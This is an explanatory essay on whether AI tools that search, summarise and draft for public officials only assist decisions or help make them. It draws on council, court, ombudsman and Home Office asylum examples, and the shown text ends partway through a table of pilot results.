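# AI as an Information Tool with a Human Final Decision: Where Assistance Ends and Automated Decision-Making Begins

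## What separates looking something up from deciding

Many councils, courts, hospitals, immigration services and employers now let staff use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work of making decisions about people, usually on the condition that a person makes the final decision. An information-tool policy lets staff use AI to look things up, summarise and draft, but requires a person to decide.

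East Sussex County Council's *Microsoft Copilot 365 (Copilot)* allows staff in the council's trial to use Microsoft's AI assistant for minutes, drafts and data analysis, but not to make decisions about residents. Employees who use it only for drafting or research need not disclose this, because in the council's view such uses "do not impact broader business processes or decision-making". Bath and North East Somerset Council also lets AI write first drafts of some documents, and a qualified officer reviews, edits and approves the final version.

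Much of what councils do with AI is clearly harmless. In *AI in Local Government*, Fenning (2026) reviewed 101 case studies and found that the most common uses were note-taking, transcription and translation. East Sussex's reasoning is harder to defend when staff apply the same capabilities to a file used to decide whether someone gets money, a job or a place to live.

In decision support, a system informs a person who then decides. In automated decision-making (ADM), a system makes a decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. In data protection law, the term ADM covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a benefit. Human involvement is meaningful when someone with the authority, discretion and competence to change the outcome considers it before it takes effect.

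Organisations do not always know whether their software is only providing information or making a decision. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), contacted 37 employers in 2025 about the software they used to sift job applicants. Most thought the rules on automated decision-making did not apply to them, but according to the ICO's *Introduction* to its findings, 16 of them were probably covered.

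### Two hundred hardship grants

In an invented case with realistic details, an officer in an English council has a 37-hour week to decide 200 applications for hardship grants, which is eleven minutes for each. Her AI tool finds the rules that apply, summarises each file and drafts the letter to the applicant. She reads what the tool produces, decides, and signs the letter.

The rules leave her considerable discretion. Since April 2026, English councils have paid such grants from a national fund. *The Crisis and Resilience Fund* (2026), central government's guidance on the fund, defines a crisis as "a circumstance of pressing need which requires immediate action". The council judges whether an applicant is in crisis, and it does not matter whether the applicant could have prevented it. The officer should take savings into account, but a payment may still be right while an applicant who cannot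 access the money immediately takes steps to release it.

An application file can contain many documents. For housing payments, Buckinghamshire Council's *Crisis and Resilience Fund policy* (2026) allows officers to ask for details of income and spending, proof of rent, records of arrears and evidence of exceptional circumstances. It also commits the council to assessing each application on its merits.

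Suppose an applicant's boiler has failed. She has £1,400 in a savings account that requires 60 days' notice, and a letter from the bank on page nine of her file confirms that she has given notice. The work on her application has eight steps.

| Step | In this file | What a tool can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules | Locate the passages on savings and broken essentials | Search the guidance and the council's policy |
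| Gather facts | Collect the form, the bank statement and the bank's letter | Extract names, dates and balances |
| Select | Settle which facts matter | Filter the facts by apparent relevance |
| Summarise | Put those facts into a few lines | Write the lines |
| Weigh | Set a cold house against money out of reach for 60 days | Compare the facts with each rule |
| Recommend | Propose an award or a refusal | Show a proposal on the screen |
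| Decide | Commit the council to an outcome | Nothing, as long as the officer must sign |
| Give reasons | Explain the outcome to the applicant | Draft the letter |

A tool can therefore take part in seven of the eight steps while the officer signs every letter. Two of the seven are easy to miss. One is selection, which nobody asks the tool to do but which happens in every summary, because a summary leaves things out. If the summary of this file includes the £1,400 and omits the bank's letter, the officer will probably refuse, and she will have applied the rule correctly to the facts in front of her. Savings alone can settle a case. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Royal Borough of Greenwich (25 003 263)* (2026), a council had refused a housing payment because of the savings in evidence at the time, and the ombudsman found no fault.

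A tool can also make a recommendation, without appearing to, by drafting the letter to an applicant. The letter has to be an award or a refusal, so if the tool drafts it before the officer has decided, the draft is a recommendation, even if the policy doesn't classify it as one.

Engineers have long divided work this way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The eight steps are a more detailed division of the same kind, adapted to paperwork about people. In the older scheme, an information-tool policy permits a lot of automation in the first two functions and is meant to forbid it in the third.

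Real tools already go further along the list than the hardship officer's. The British government is testing one with three councils for householder planning applications, such as loft conversions and extensions. *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, one of the developers, describes a tool that extracts the site information, finds and cites the relevant policies, makes a first assessment of whether the application complies, summarises the consultation letters, and drafts the report with its rationale and proposed conditions. *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system* (Maltby and Leow, 2026), written for Faculty, another developer, adds that the tool will recommend acceptance, acceptance with conditions or refusal. The government's press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, describes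 the output more mildly, as "an initial assessment" that officers can consider.

All three accounts stress that the planning officer makes the final decision. Maltby and Leow also leave part of the weighing to her, since she is to use her judgement where policies overlap or conflict. She can override the tool's suggestions, but only the seventh step is entirely hers.

### What comes back when the officer asks

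Calling AI a lookup tool invites comparison with search engines, so it helps to be clear about what each returns. Suppose the hardship officer wants to know whether money in a notice account counts as savings.

A search engine returns a ranked list of existing documents, with short extracts. A user opens the government's guidance, finds the relevant paragraph and reads the original wording. The ranking influences which document she opens, but she can see who wrote it and when.

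A language model answers her question by generating new text. It has learned from an enormous body of writing which words tend to follow which, and it builds its answer piece by piece from those patterns. Used alone, it consults no documents. The answer may well be right, but the present fund replaced the Household Support Fund in April 2026, and a model whose training ended before then could fluently describe the wrong scheme.

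A third design joins the two. The system first searches a collection such as the council's own policies, then copies the best-matching passages into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them, usually with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The officer can follow a link and compare the answer with the passage, which makes the thing a good deal more like a search result. What she has in front of her is still new text, though, and if the search missed a relevant paragraph the answer gives her no sign of the gap. (All three kinds of system can mislead her, at different rates and in different ways.)

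The comparison fits the first of the eight steps best and the fourth much less well, because a search engine has no equivalent of summarising a forty-page file in five lines. Apolitical describes how three South Wales councils use Copilot. In one of them, Rhondda Cynon Taf, social care staff have it draft and summarise documents for assessments and case notes, and the worker remains responsible for the final record. This arrangement is common under information-tool policies, but people wouldn't ordinarily call it looking something up.

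### In the loop, on the loop

People who defend these arrangements often say there is a "human in the loop". Because the phrase has been used for so many set-ups, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to define it by cause and effect. A person is in the loop, and her role is constitutive, if the process cannot produce any outcome unless she acts. She is on the loop, and her role is corrective, if the process produces outcomes by default and she can prevent, change or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

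The hardship office could use the same tool, screen and 200 files in two ways. Each letter could wait until the officer presses "approve", or the letters could go out at five o'clock unless she has stopped them. If she falls ill on Wednesday and nobody covers for her, the remaining applicants hear nothing under the first arrangement, but they all get the tool's decision under the second.

On the scale of automation levels that Parasuraman and colleagues used, these versions are adjacent. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this step is a change in kind, which the scale represents as one more increment.

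In *Using AI automation to deliver rapid crisis support at scale*, Dale describes a 2025 Norfolk County Council hardship scheme that combined looking up information with deciding. The AI only read the name, address and closing balance off each applicant's bank statement. Fixed rules then checked eligibility. If an application passed every check, the system issued the award automatically. If it failed one, or if the AI's reading of the statement was uncertain, it went to a member of staff, so no one was refused without human involvement. Four staff handled 1,664 applications in the busiest week, or 416 each. The council estimated that it might have needed 32 people at the old manual rate of 52 each.

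Norfolk's staff were therefore a gate for refusals. For awards, they made spot checks and looked over the outgoing batch for oddities, such as an unusually high total, before sending it to partner organisations. If no voucher could leave without this final check, someone was in the loop for the batch, although nobody had considered the individual award. The case also shows that the amount of AI in a process is a poor guide to who decides. Some of Norfolk's outcomes were automatic even though AI took only one of the eight steps, whereas the planning tool contributes to seven and none of its outcomes are automatic.

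Baum and Laux point out that the same person can be in the loop for one part of a task and on the loop for another. This is awkward for information-tool policies when applied to the eight steps. The hardship officer is in the loop for the decision, since no letter goes out without her. But she is at best on the loop for the selection of facts, because the tool selects them by default and she can correct it only by opening the file and noticing what the summary lacks.

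A person can act as a gate without thinking about the decision, since Baum and Laux's definition includes any compulsory sign-off, "however routine". Someone who rubber-stamps a system's output, approving it without considering whether it is right, is therefore still in the loop. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment software that grades candidates red, amber or green and lets the hiring manager see every score and answer. The manager reads the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one. The same person can therefore make some decisions herself and pass others straight through. The ICO's wider draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), takes the same position.

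Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It is harder to see from outside than rubber-stamping, in which the person does not look at the case at all. Someone subject to automation bias may look carefully, form a doubt and then drop it because the system's output contradicts it. How common this is among trained decision-makers is an empirical question. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, argues that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations.

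Baum and Laux's second test concerns thinking instead of causes. They ask whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. A judge with a risk score could have, because she can reason from the case itself. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display could not. The hardship officer is like the judge, because she can open the full file with one click. But the test requires only that she could use the file, not that she does. With eleven minutes per application, she may never open it, and she would still pass both tests because she is a necessary link in the chain and has an independent way to reach her own view.

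Organisations that adopt information-tool policies draw the line between assistance and decision at the seventh of the eight steps. If a person decides at that step, they count whatever the tool does at the others as assistance. Critics reply that selecting, summarising and recommending shape the outcome enough to be part of deciding it. Others would stop requiring a person's signature where it adds little and have organisations automate those decisions openly, with safeguards and a way to challenge the result.

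## The case for treating AI as a search or drafting tool

Most organisations that treat AI as assistance when a person signs off the decision explain it to their staff by comparing it with a web search, a colleague's memo or a first draft. The comparison has practical effects because staff already know the rules for using these things. They know not to copy a figure from a website without checking it, and a manager who signs a letter that someone else drafted knows she is answerable for it.

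The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies to judges in England and Wales, groups AI tools with "any other information available on the internet". The tools may help a judge find material that she would recognise as correct but does not have to hand. They are a poor way to find new information that she cannot verify. This describes how an expert uses a search engine to recover something half remembered, whereas most people search for things they don't know.

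Two Australian complaints bodies make the same comparison by leaving AI search out of their rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) requires staff to have an approved purpose for any AI they use, except for early experiments and "purely incidental" uses such as internet searches with AI features. The New South Wales Ombudsman's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) has a similar exception for Google searches that involve no confidential information. Both policies therefore cover an answer from a chatbot but not the same answer generated at the top of a Google results page.

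Universities disagree about the likeness. "Just another tool" is the first of the University of Huddersfield's *Principles for using AI for University staff*, though the university goes on there to distinguish AI from search engines. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Assessment*, an older guide for university teaching, contains the opposite advice: "Do not treat LLMs as search engines." (LLMs are large language models.)

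The Commonwealth Ombudsman compares AI that summarises documents or supports research to a memo written for a decision-maker by staff who have no power to decide. This is probably the best comparison for decisions about people. Senior officials have long worked from other people's summaries, and everyone involved knows that the writer chooses what to include. But the official can also ask the writer why she left something out, and the writer shares the blame if the omission mattered.

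Newsrooms tend to treat AI as a less trusted helper. Poynter (2023) reported that the Associated Press told its journalists to treat AI output as "unvetted source material". The Traverse City Business News, a Michigan business paper, says in its *AI policy* (2026) that it uses AI "almost like an intern" and does not let it touch the final product.

### What the rules allow and forbid

The detailed rules vary more than the comparisons do. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) governs staff who investigate complaints about British public services. The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) apply to city employees, and Honolulu Civil Beat's *Civil Beat's Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) covers a non-profit newsroom. AIP's *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal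 Reviews* describes an earlier notice from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to reviewers of its grant applications. SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, offers employers an older template that mentions Google's Bard and lets them choose between a ban, limited use and open use.

| Source | Staff may use AI to | Staff may not | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | Summarise text, transcribe meetings, write memoranda | Rely on unchecked output; legal research and analysis are "not recommended" | Not generally required |
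| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Summarise, research, find relevant information, suggest a structure | Let AI make discretionary decisions, ask it for a specific decision, or have it write text for outsiders | Public statement about AI use in general |
| Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | Get summaries, evidence and recommendations | Let AI decide a complaint that has passed triage | Complainants may know whether AI played a part, and what part |
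| City and County of San Francisco | Quote or paraphrase output, with a citation | Rely on AI for decisions without expert review | Notice to people affected, if AI contributed substantially |
| Honolulu Civil Beat | Transcribe, help with code, collect public web data | Write stories, create or alter photos | Published pledge to readers |
| AIP, on the NSF | Put public information into public tools | Upload proposals or review records to unapproved tools | Applicants encouraged to mark AI-generated parts |
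| SHRM, limited use | Ask general questions, brainstorm, draft emails | Put AI text in final work, enter company data | Tell the manager, cite the chatbot |

Bodies that make decisions about people all reserve the decision for a person, but they differ on whether AI may recommend one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells staff not to ask AI to recommend a specific decision. If it suggests one unprompted, they should record that they considered the matter independently. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman allows AI to help caseworkers by making recommendations. It promises a human decision only on complaints that have passed triage. Before that point, its policy leaves room for an automated decision, with human review as a safeguard.

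They also disagree about drafting. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff may ask AI for subheadings, or for the key points to put in an executive summary, but not for the text of a letter, a report or an email to a party. The office reasons that readers might doubt it had considered a matter independently, and that proofreaders often miss plausible errors. Under this rule, the hardship officer's tool described earlier could not draft her letters. It could still choose the facts and summarise the file, and the bank's letter went missing at that stage.

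Some rules treat an AI draft as a starting point. SHRM's limited-use version lets employees have a chatbot draft an email or letter but bars chatbot text from "final work products of any kind", so they presumably have to rewrite the draft. The NSW Ombudsman explicitly requires officers to rewrite AI text until it is substantially their own work.

That office has also changed its approach to using AI in decisions. The NSW Ombudsman's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) barred staff from using public AI tools even to "provide input into" a substantive decision, such as the assessment of a complaint, unless they obtained special approval after a risk assessment. The office had no private tools at the time. The 2026 policy has no such general ban, but officers may use only tools on the office's register, and only for the purposes listed there. They still may not use any tool for recruitment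 decisions.

Every organisation wants staff to verify what AI gives them, but how they do this depends on the output. Staff can check a date or a legal citation against its source. SHRM's template forbids employees from using factual claims for which they can't find a reliable source, and the State of Oregon tells its staff that AI output must never be their only source. But to find what a summary omits, staff have to read the original. The English judiciary therefore tells judges that they "must always read the underlying documents". The Commonwealth Ombudsman comes close to this by requiring decision-makers to personally consider any arguments a party has made.

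The most precise clauses limit what data staff may enter into AI tools, and they mostly protect confidentiality. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that in Australia's Department of Finance, the tool an employee may use depends on the classification of the data, not the task. The US Department of the Interior (2026) bars sensitive data from "web" modes, which send a prompt over public networks to search the internet, and permits it in "work" modes only after authorisation and configuration. Such rules protect an applicant's bank statement from leaks, but they don't stop an approved, secure tool from summarising it badly. They also mean that staff must keep the case file out of the AI functions most like a web search.

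### Promises that outsiders can check

An outsider can check some of these clauses without the organisation's help. The NSW Ombudsman commits to publishing its register of approved tools, so anyone can see whether the register exists and what it covers. San Francisco's notices must name the tool, confirm that staff reviewed the work and give a contact for corrections, so a resident who receives one can check for all three. But if no notice arrives, the resident can't tell whether staff did not use AI or forgot to send the notice.

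Other clauses create records that stay inside the organisation. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman logs all prompts and outputs, and the NSW Ombudsman keeps an intranet log of AI use behind published or decision-related material. An auditor could learn a lot from either log. Under AGS (2024), lawyers at the Australian Government Solicitor record the platform, question, answer and date whenever they rely on generated information. Someone else could then compare what the tool produced with what the lawyer did.

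The central promise, that AI does not decide outcomes, is usually the hardest to test. The Motor Ombudsman's *Our Approach to AI and Technology* describes AI "structuring information, highlighting key details" for the people who settle disputes between British motorists and garages, and adds that it "plays no role in determining outcomes". No outsider could confirm that AI plays no role, and the claim fits poorly with using it to highlight key details. A case handler who sees the highlighted details first will often give them more weight, and there would be little point in highlighting them if it made no difference.

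Such sentences also appear in more than one organisation's statements. ANU Cybernetics, at the Australian National University, tracks the AI statements of Australian government agencies and marks wording that comes from a template or appears elsewhere. It found one department's paragraph on AI oversight in the statements of three other agencies. The Office of the Inspector-General of Aged Care states that it does not use AI "to make decisions, exercise powers, or determine outcomes". Shared wording can reflect a sensible common standard, but readers can learn very little from it about what happens in any particular office.

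Research that compares policies has trouble keeping up with changes to them, and the policies themselves lag behind the technology. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a review of studies of newsroom rules, cautions that newsrooms may have changed their policies since the studies appeared.

A written rule can also fail in an organisation that understands the risk well. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had fabricated. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledges that the site had for years covered the dangers of relying on AI and had a written policy reflecting them. A fabricated quotation is easy to expose because the person quoted knows what he said. An omission is harder to notice, since the applicant with £1,400 in a notice account knows about the bank's letter but not that a summary left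 it out.

### The argument from existing responsibility

Defenders of information-tool policies can accept most of this and still hold that special rules for AI are largely unnecessary. They start from the duties a decision-maker already has. A judge who takes a wrong date from a chatbot has made the same mistake as one who takes it from a textbook, and the same appeal corrects both. It would be odd to demand a declaration from an official who checked a point with AI but not from a colleague who relied on an outdated website.

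Under the English judiciary's guidance on AI, judges are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name", and they have no general duty to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. If they follow the guidance, AI is potentially "a useful secondary tool", like the law books and assistants they already use without mentioning them. Socitm, an association for people who run technology in British public services, similarly says in its template for councils that a decision supported by AI remains the responsibility of the human who makes it.

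Judge Christopher McNall's use of AI in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) shows what that responsibility can look like in practice. The First-tier Tribunal case arose from eleven appeals about tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. McNall had to decide, as a preliminary question, which documents the tax authority, HMRC, should disclose to the taxpayers. He announced that he had used AI in a decision for the first time, mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with AI.

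McNall explained that he thought the case suitable because both sides had put everything in writing, there was no hearing, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was telling the truth. Weighing the arguments and framing the order were "entirely mine", he wrote, and "I am the decision-maker". In terms of the eight steps, he used AI for the summary but not for the weighing or the decision.

McNall took his standard from an Upper Tribunal ruling that a fair reading of a decision must show the judge's independent judgement. Readers can apply this test themselves, and his reasons hold up well. He set out five possible explanations for letters missing from HMRC's case and called one of them "inherently implausible". He then ordered a further search, narrowed part of the taxpayers' request and refused them HMRC's internal papers altogether. Readers can't tell from the reasons whether a summary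 omitted anything, but the parties were well placed to notice because they had written the submissions.

Judge Kevin Newsom, of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, also volunteered that he had used AI, though for a different task. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) was a dispute over whether a landscaper's insurance covered a claim about an in-ground trampoline he had installed. In a concurring opinion, Newsom described asking ChatGPT and Google's Bard what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether it includes such work. He suggested that judges might consult language models alongside dictionaries, since the models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing. The court had decided the appeal on another ground, so the answers did not affect the outcome.

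Newsom returned to the idea in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), where the question was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the victim. He asked three models the same question about the phrase, ten times each. The answers varied in wording but had a common core, and he presented them as a supplement to the usual evidence of meaning.

McNall applied AI to the papers in the case but not to the law, while Newsom asked it about legal wording. The English guidance supports McNall's use more, since it lists summarising as a potentially useful task and does not recommend AI for legal research or analysis. Yet if a dictionary-style answer about "landscaping" is wrong, any lawyer can dispute it because it appears in the opinion, while only the judge may ever see a faulty summary.

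The judges' existing responsibility for their decisions works well in these examples because they published full reasons, and the parties had lawyers and could check those reasons for errors. It also helped that both judges chose to disclose their use of AI. Two US federal trial judges, by contrast, explained their offices' use of AI only after withdrawing faulty orders in 2025. A hardship applicant who receives a three-paragraph refusal has much less reasoning to check, and the officer's duty to decide properly is harder to enforce.

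### Stakes, bans and time

Defenders also argue that rules should depend on the stakes of a decision, not the tool used. AI is now part of search engines, predictive text and office software, so a rule that applied to any use of AI would cover trivial work. It would also miss simpler software that does serious harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's definition of AI excludes spreadsheets and fixed rules, although software that applies a fixed rule can deny someone money just as effectively as a language model can.

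In practice this means grading uses by risk. At the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a low-risk use needs only part of the assessment form and one senior official's approval. A high-risk use goes to the executive committee, and the office must then review it at least once a year. Socitm's template calls for detailed records only where a use is sensitive or could change someone's life, and exempts routine drafting. It also advises councils to compare AI with current practice rather than an ideal standard. This is fair, because tired officers leave things out of summaries too, and counting only the AI's omissions doesn't show that the old arrangement was better.

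It is hard to decide what counts as a routine use. Under the staff policy of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that campaigns against irresponsible uses of technology, an employee who asks a chatbot to list the chief executives of the big technology companies generally need not write a note about it, because the result is easy to check. An employee who discusses "some key developments" in those companies' history with the chatbot should write one, because the developments it selects could shape the whole project. By this test, summarising a hardship file is a substantial use, even if it feels routine.

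Another argument is that if employers forbid a tool that staff find helpful, some will use it on their own phones and accounts, where the employer has no log and no control over the data. Existing rules suggest that organisations take this risk seriously. The NSW Ombudsman bans "shadow" use on personal devices and accounts, even for approved tools and purposes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has blocked many unapproved tools, but warns staff that they must avoid unapproved tools "whether or not access is prevented".

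Australia's government has acted on similar reasoning. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* lets public servants use public tools provided they remain accountable and AI does not make final decisions. According to the OECD, the agency wanted to reduce information security risks and let staff build practical skills, so it gave agencies the confidence to open access quickly and cheaply. This is a good argument against a total ban, but it doesn't help to choose between loose and careful permission, since both give staff a legitimate tool. A demanding procedure could even push people back to their phones if it takes long enough.

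The last argument is that AI can save time. In *VP Evans*, McNall quoted a direction from the Senior President of Tribunals to make full use of tools that help in the "swift production of decisions". Faster work on easy cases can leave more time for difficult ones. Suppose 150 of the hardship officer's 200 files are simple, and AI cuts each of them from eleven minutes to seven. She saves ten hours, enough to spend twelve more minutes on each of the 50 harder files, roughly doubling the time each one gets.

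For an applicant with a complicated life, that could matter more than any clause about human oversight. But it depends on how the officer saves the four minutes. Nobody is worse off if she types less and finds the rules faster, but if she reads the summary instead of the file, she may put a case like the broken boiler in the wrong pile. A rule like the judges', to read all the underlying documents, would catch the error but use up much of the time saved. Nothing stops a council from using the ten hours for a larger caseload, either.

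### A role without a procedure

The most immediate objection is that "a human decides" specifies who signs but not what she must read first, what she should look for, or how anyone could tell that she had done it. Helming and Marsh found this gap in many existing guidelines in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, published by AlgorithmWatch in June 2026. The guidelines tell people to check AI output, usually for wrong facts and obvious bias, but rarely mention the effect of what the output includes, leaves out or puts first.

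Helming and Marsh give the example of an official who asks for the best way to reduce traffic in cities. One answer recommends charging drivers, because it is the most efficient solution. Another recommends more public transport, because it serves people on all incomes. Both are defensible on the facts, so either would pass a fact-check, and an official who received only one might never notice that it depended on a particular meaning of "best". Helming and Marsh want the official to treat every answer as a first draft full of choices she did not make, and to record which ones she accepted or challenged.

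Defenders reply that a single procedure could not suit every use and would soon be out of date. In iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM*, an official named Spence says there is "absolutely no point giving people strict rules with AI", because the tools and their uses change too quickly. Her department sets broad guardrails and requires staff to verify outputs and take responsibility for the results. AlgorithmWatch also avoids hard rules for its own employees, but warns other organisations that this works only with staff who already worry about the risks, and that stricter rules may suit the rest.

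They can also point out that the procedure often already exists outside the AI policy. Judges have to give reasons. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's decision-makers must independently satisfy themselves of the relevant circumstances and record how and why they used their powers. Where a profession has duties like these, "a human decides" implies that someone will carry them out. The phrase doesn't create those duties when a council or employer copies it from a template for staff who have eleven minutes per file and no such training.

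Even where the duties are strong, it is unclear how much an instruction achieves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman ranks five ways of controlling a risk from AI, from most to least preferred: changing the work so that the risk does not arise, preventing the risk with technology, monitoring it with technology, training staff, and telling staff not to do something. Its ban on asking AI for a decision belongs in the last category unless software can enforce it. No software can make an official satisfy herself independently, so unless the office redesigns the work, that requirement depends on training and instruction, the two lowest-ranked controls.

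## The case that shaping a decision is part of making it

An official can follow her employer's AI policy and still decide wrongly because of something she never saw. Critics of information-tool policies start from this possibility and argue that whoever prepares the material for a decision makes part of the decision, even if someone else signs it. They hold that the same is true when software prepares the material.

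The argument has two premises. The first is that a decision-maker can weigh only the facts and rules that reach her, in the form in which they reach her. The second is that someone or something has to select, order and word that material, and different choices would sometimes have led her to a different result. In those cases, the preparation settled part of the outcome before she began. A tool can therefore make part of a decision without recommending anything.

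For the hardship applicant with £1,400 in savings, leaving the bank's letter out of the summary would probably turn a payment into a refusal. Order can matter too, since an officer with eleven minutes may make up her mind before she reaches the last line. Wording can also matter, because "has savings of £1,400" and "cannot touch her savings for 60 days" are both true of this applicant, but the first supports refusal and the second supports payment.

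A summary can omit some details, such as the make of the boiler, without affecting the decision. A tool's share in making the decision depends on how often another fair summary of the same file would have changed the outcome. That probably happens rarely in simple cases and more often in cases that are close or depend on a detail.

If shaping a decision is part of making it, then the colleague who writes a memo, the interpreter at an interview and the clerk who assembles the file all decide in part. People who hold this view can accept that, though an obvious objection is that it counts too many people as decision-makers. Courts make interpreters take an oath because a wrong word can change a case, and on their view software calls for comparable care.

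Defenders can also say that influencing a decision is different from making it, as when a good barrister influences a judgment that the judge still makes. That is true, but the judge knows which side the barrister is on and also hears from the other side. The officer's summary comes from her own employer's system, and nobody is there to argue that it should have been written differently.

The most practical reply is that the officer can open the file. If she reads all of it, the summary can affect only her sense of what matters. The strength of this reply therefore depends a good deal on what people read once they have a summary.

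If the argument works, the law could treat influential preparation as itself a decision, as the EU's highest court did for some credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. More modestly, organisations could test the preparation, record it and correct its mistakes as carefully as they do with the decision. This more modest conclusion holds even if preparation changes outcomes only sometimes.

### "Humanwashing"

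*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" makes this influence harder to see. The title term, modeled on "greenwashing", refers to language that mentions a human to put an AI system in the best possible light, without disclosing the system's possible downsides.

They trace the problem to a confusion between two kinds of loop. Engineers who studied remotely operated machines drew a control loop, in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to the motors. A human who can monitor or reprogram the controller is part of that loop. In everyday speech, someone whose friends keep her "in the loop" only receives information, and nobody normally expects her to act on it. When an organisation describes its caseworkers as "in the loop", it reassures people by suggesting that the caseworkers are part of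 a control loop, but their position may be closer to that of someone who is only kept informed.

Critics argue that curating the information a person sees is part of making the decision. Wilson and colleagues distinguish automated monitoring, which only gives people information, from automated action, which issues directives. This distinction seems to support the defenders, because a summary of a file is information. But Wilson and colleagues also describe the information as "curated", so the critics' argument still applies to it.

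When the phrase refers to a system that makes or supports decisions, Wilson and colleagues propose asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, the phrase is probably humanwashing. They draw on Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and escape blame for the harm.

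Wilson and colleagues' paper is conceptual, and they have yet to carry out the surveys and fieldwork they propose on people who do this work. Their test is also demanding. A person may have an effect that nobody has studied, so a good arrangement could fail the test in its first year. That seems fair when an organisation offers the human as its main assurance that a system is safe, and less fair when it has other safeguards. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a compulsory sign-off is enough to put a person in the loop, whereas Wilson and colleagues' test requires evidence of the difference she makes.

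### Two tools for asylum claims

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides whether people who seek asylum in the UK are refugees. A caseworker judges whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, relying on what the applicant said at interview and on information about conditions in the country they fled. The Home Office now has one AI tool for the interviews and another for the country information.

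Asylum Case Summarisation extracts information from interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and writes a short summary for the caseworker. With Asylum Policy Search, the caseworker types a question about country policy into a chat window, and the tool finds and summarises passages from the Home Office's country notes and its answers to earlier requests for country information.

Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights in Britain, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the Home Office finished rolling out the search tool to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025 and gave the summary tool to all caseworkers in April 2026. It also reports that both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. That model dates from 2024, and a newer one might well make fewer mistakes.

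The planning tool described earlier proposes an outcome, but neither asylum tool does, and neither drafts the letter to the applicant. In terms of the eight steps, the search tool finds and summarises rules, while the summary tool gathers, selects and summarises facts. Any influence they have on outcomes must therefore come from selection and wording, which makes them a good test of the critics' argument.

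An AI tool can mislead a caseworker by leaving out a relevant fact. Suppose an applicant says on page 12 of her transcript that she reported her husband to the police, and on page 41 that the officer who took her statement was his cousin. A summary that includes only the first fact makes it look as though the police could protect her. Or suppose a country note says that police in the capital act on reports of domestic violence but that rural stations turn women away. An answer that includes only the first half would mislead a caseworker whose applicant comes from a village.

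Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that summarising an asylum case "necessarily requires omission, simplification, and selection". It adds that country notes are themselves summaries, so the search tool produces summaries of summaries, almost exclusively from Home Office documents. A caseworker who looked up the note herself would also be reading the Home Office's selection, but the tool adds another layer of summary. The group goes further than its evidence when it predicts that the technology will not improve accuracy or efficiency at all.

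### What the pilots measured

The Home Office tested both tools in 2024 and published the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In each pilot, some caseworkers used the tool, others worked as before, and both groups logged information about every case. The Home Office chose available offices rather than a representative sample.

| | Summary tool | Search tool |
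|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes of reviewing transcripts | 37 minutes of looking for country information |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
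| Confidence | 23% of users not fully confident in the summaries | 79% confident in the tool's accuracy, 5% not confident |
| Would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

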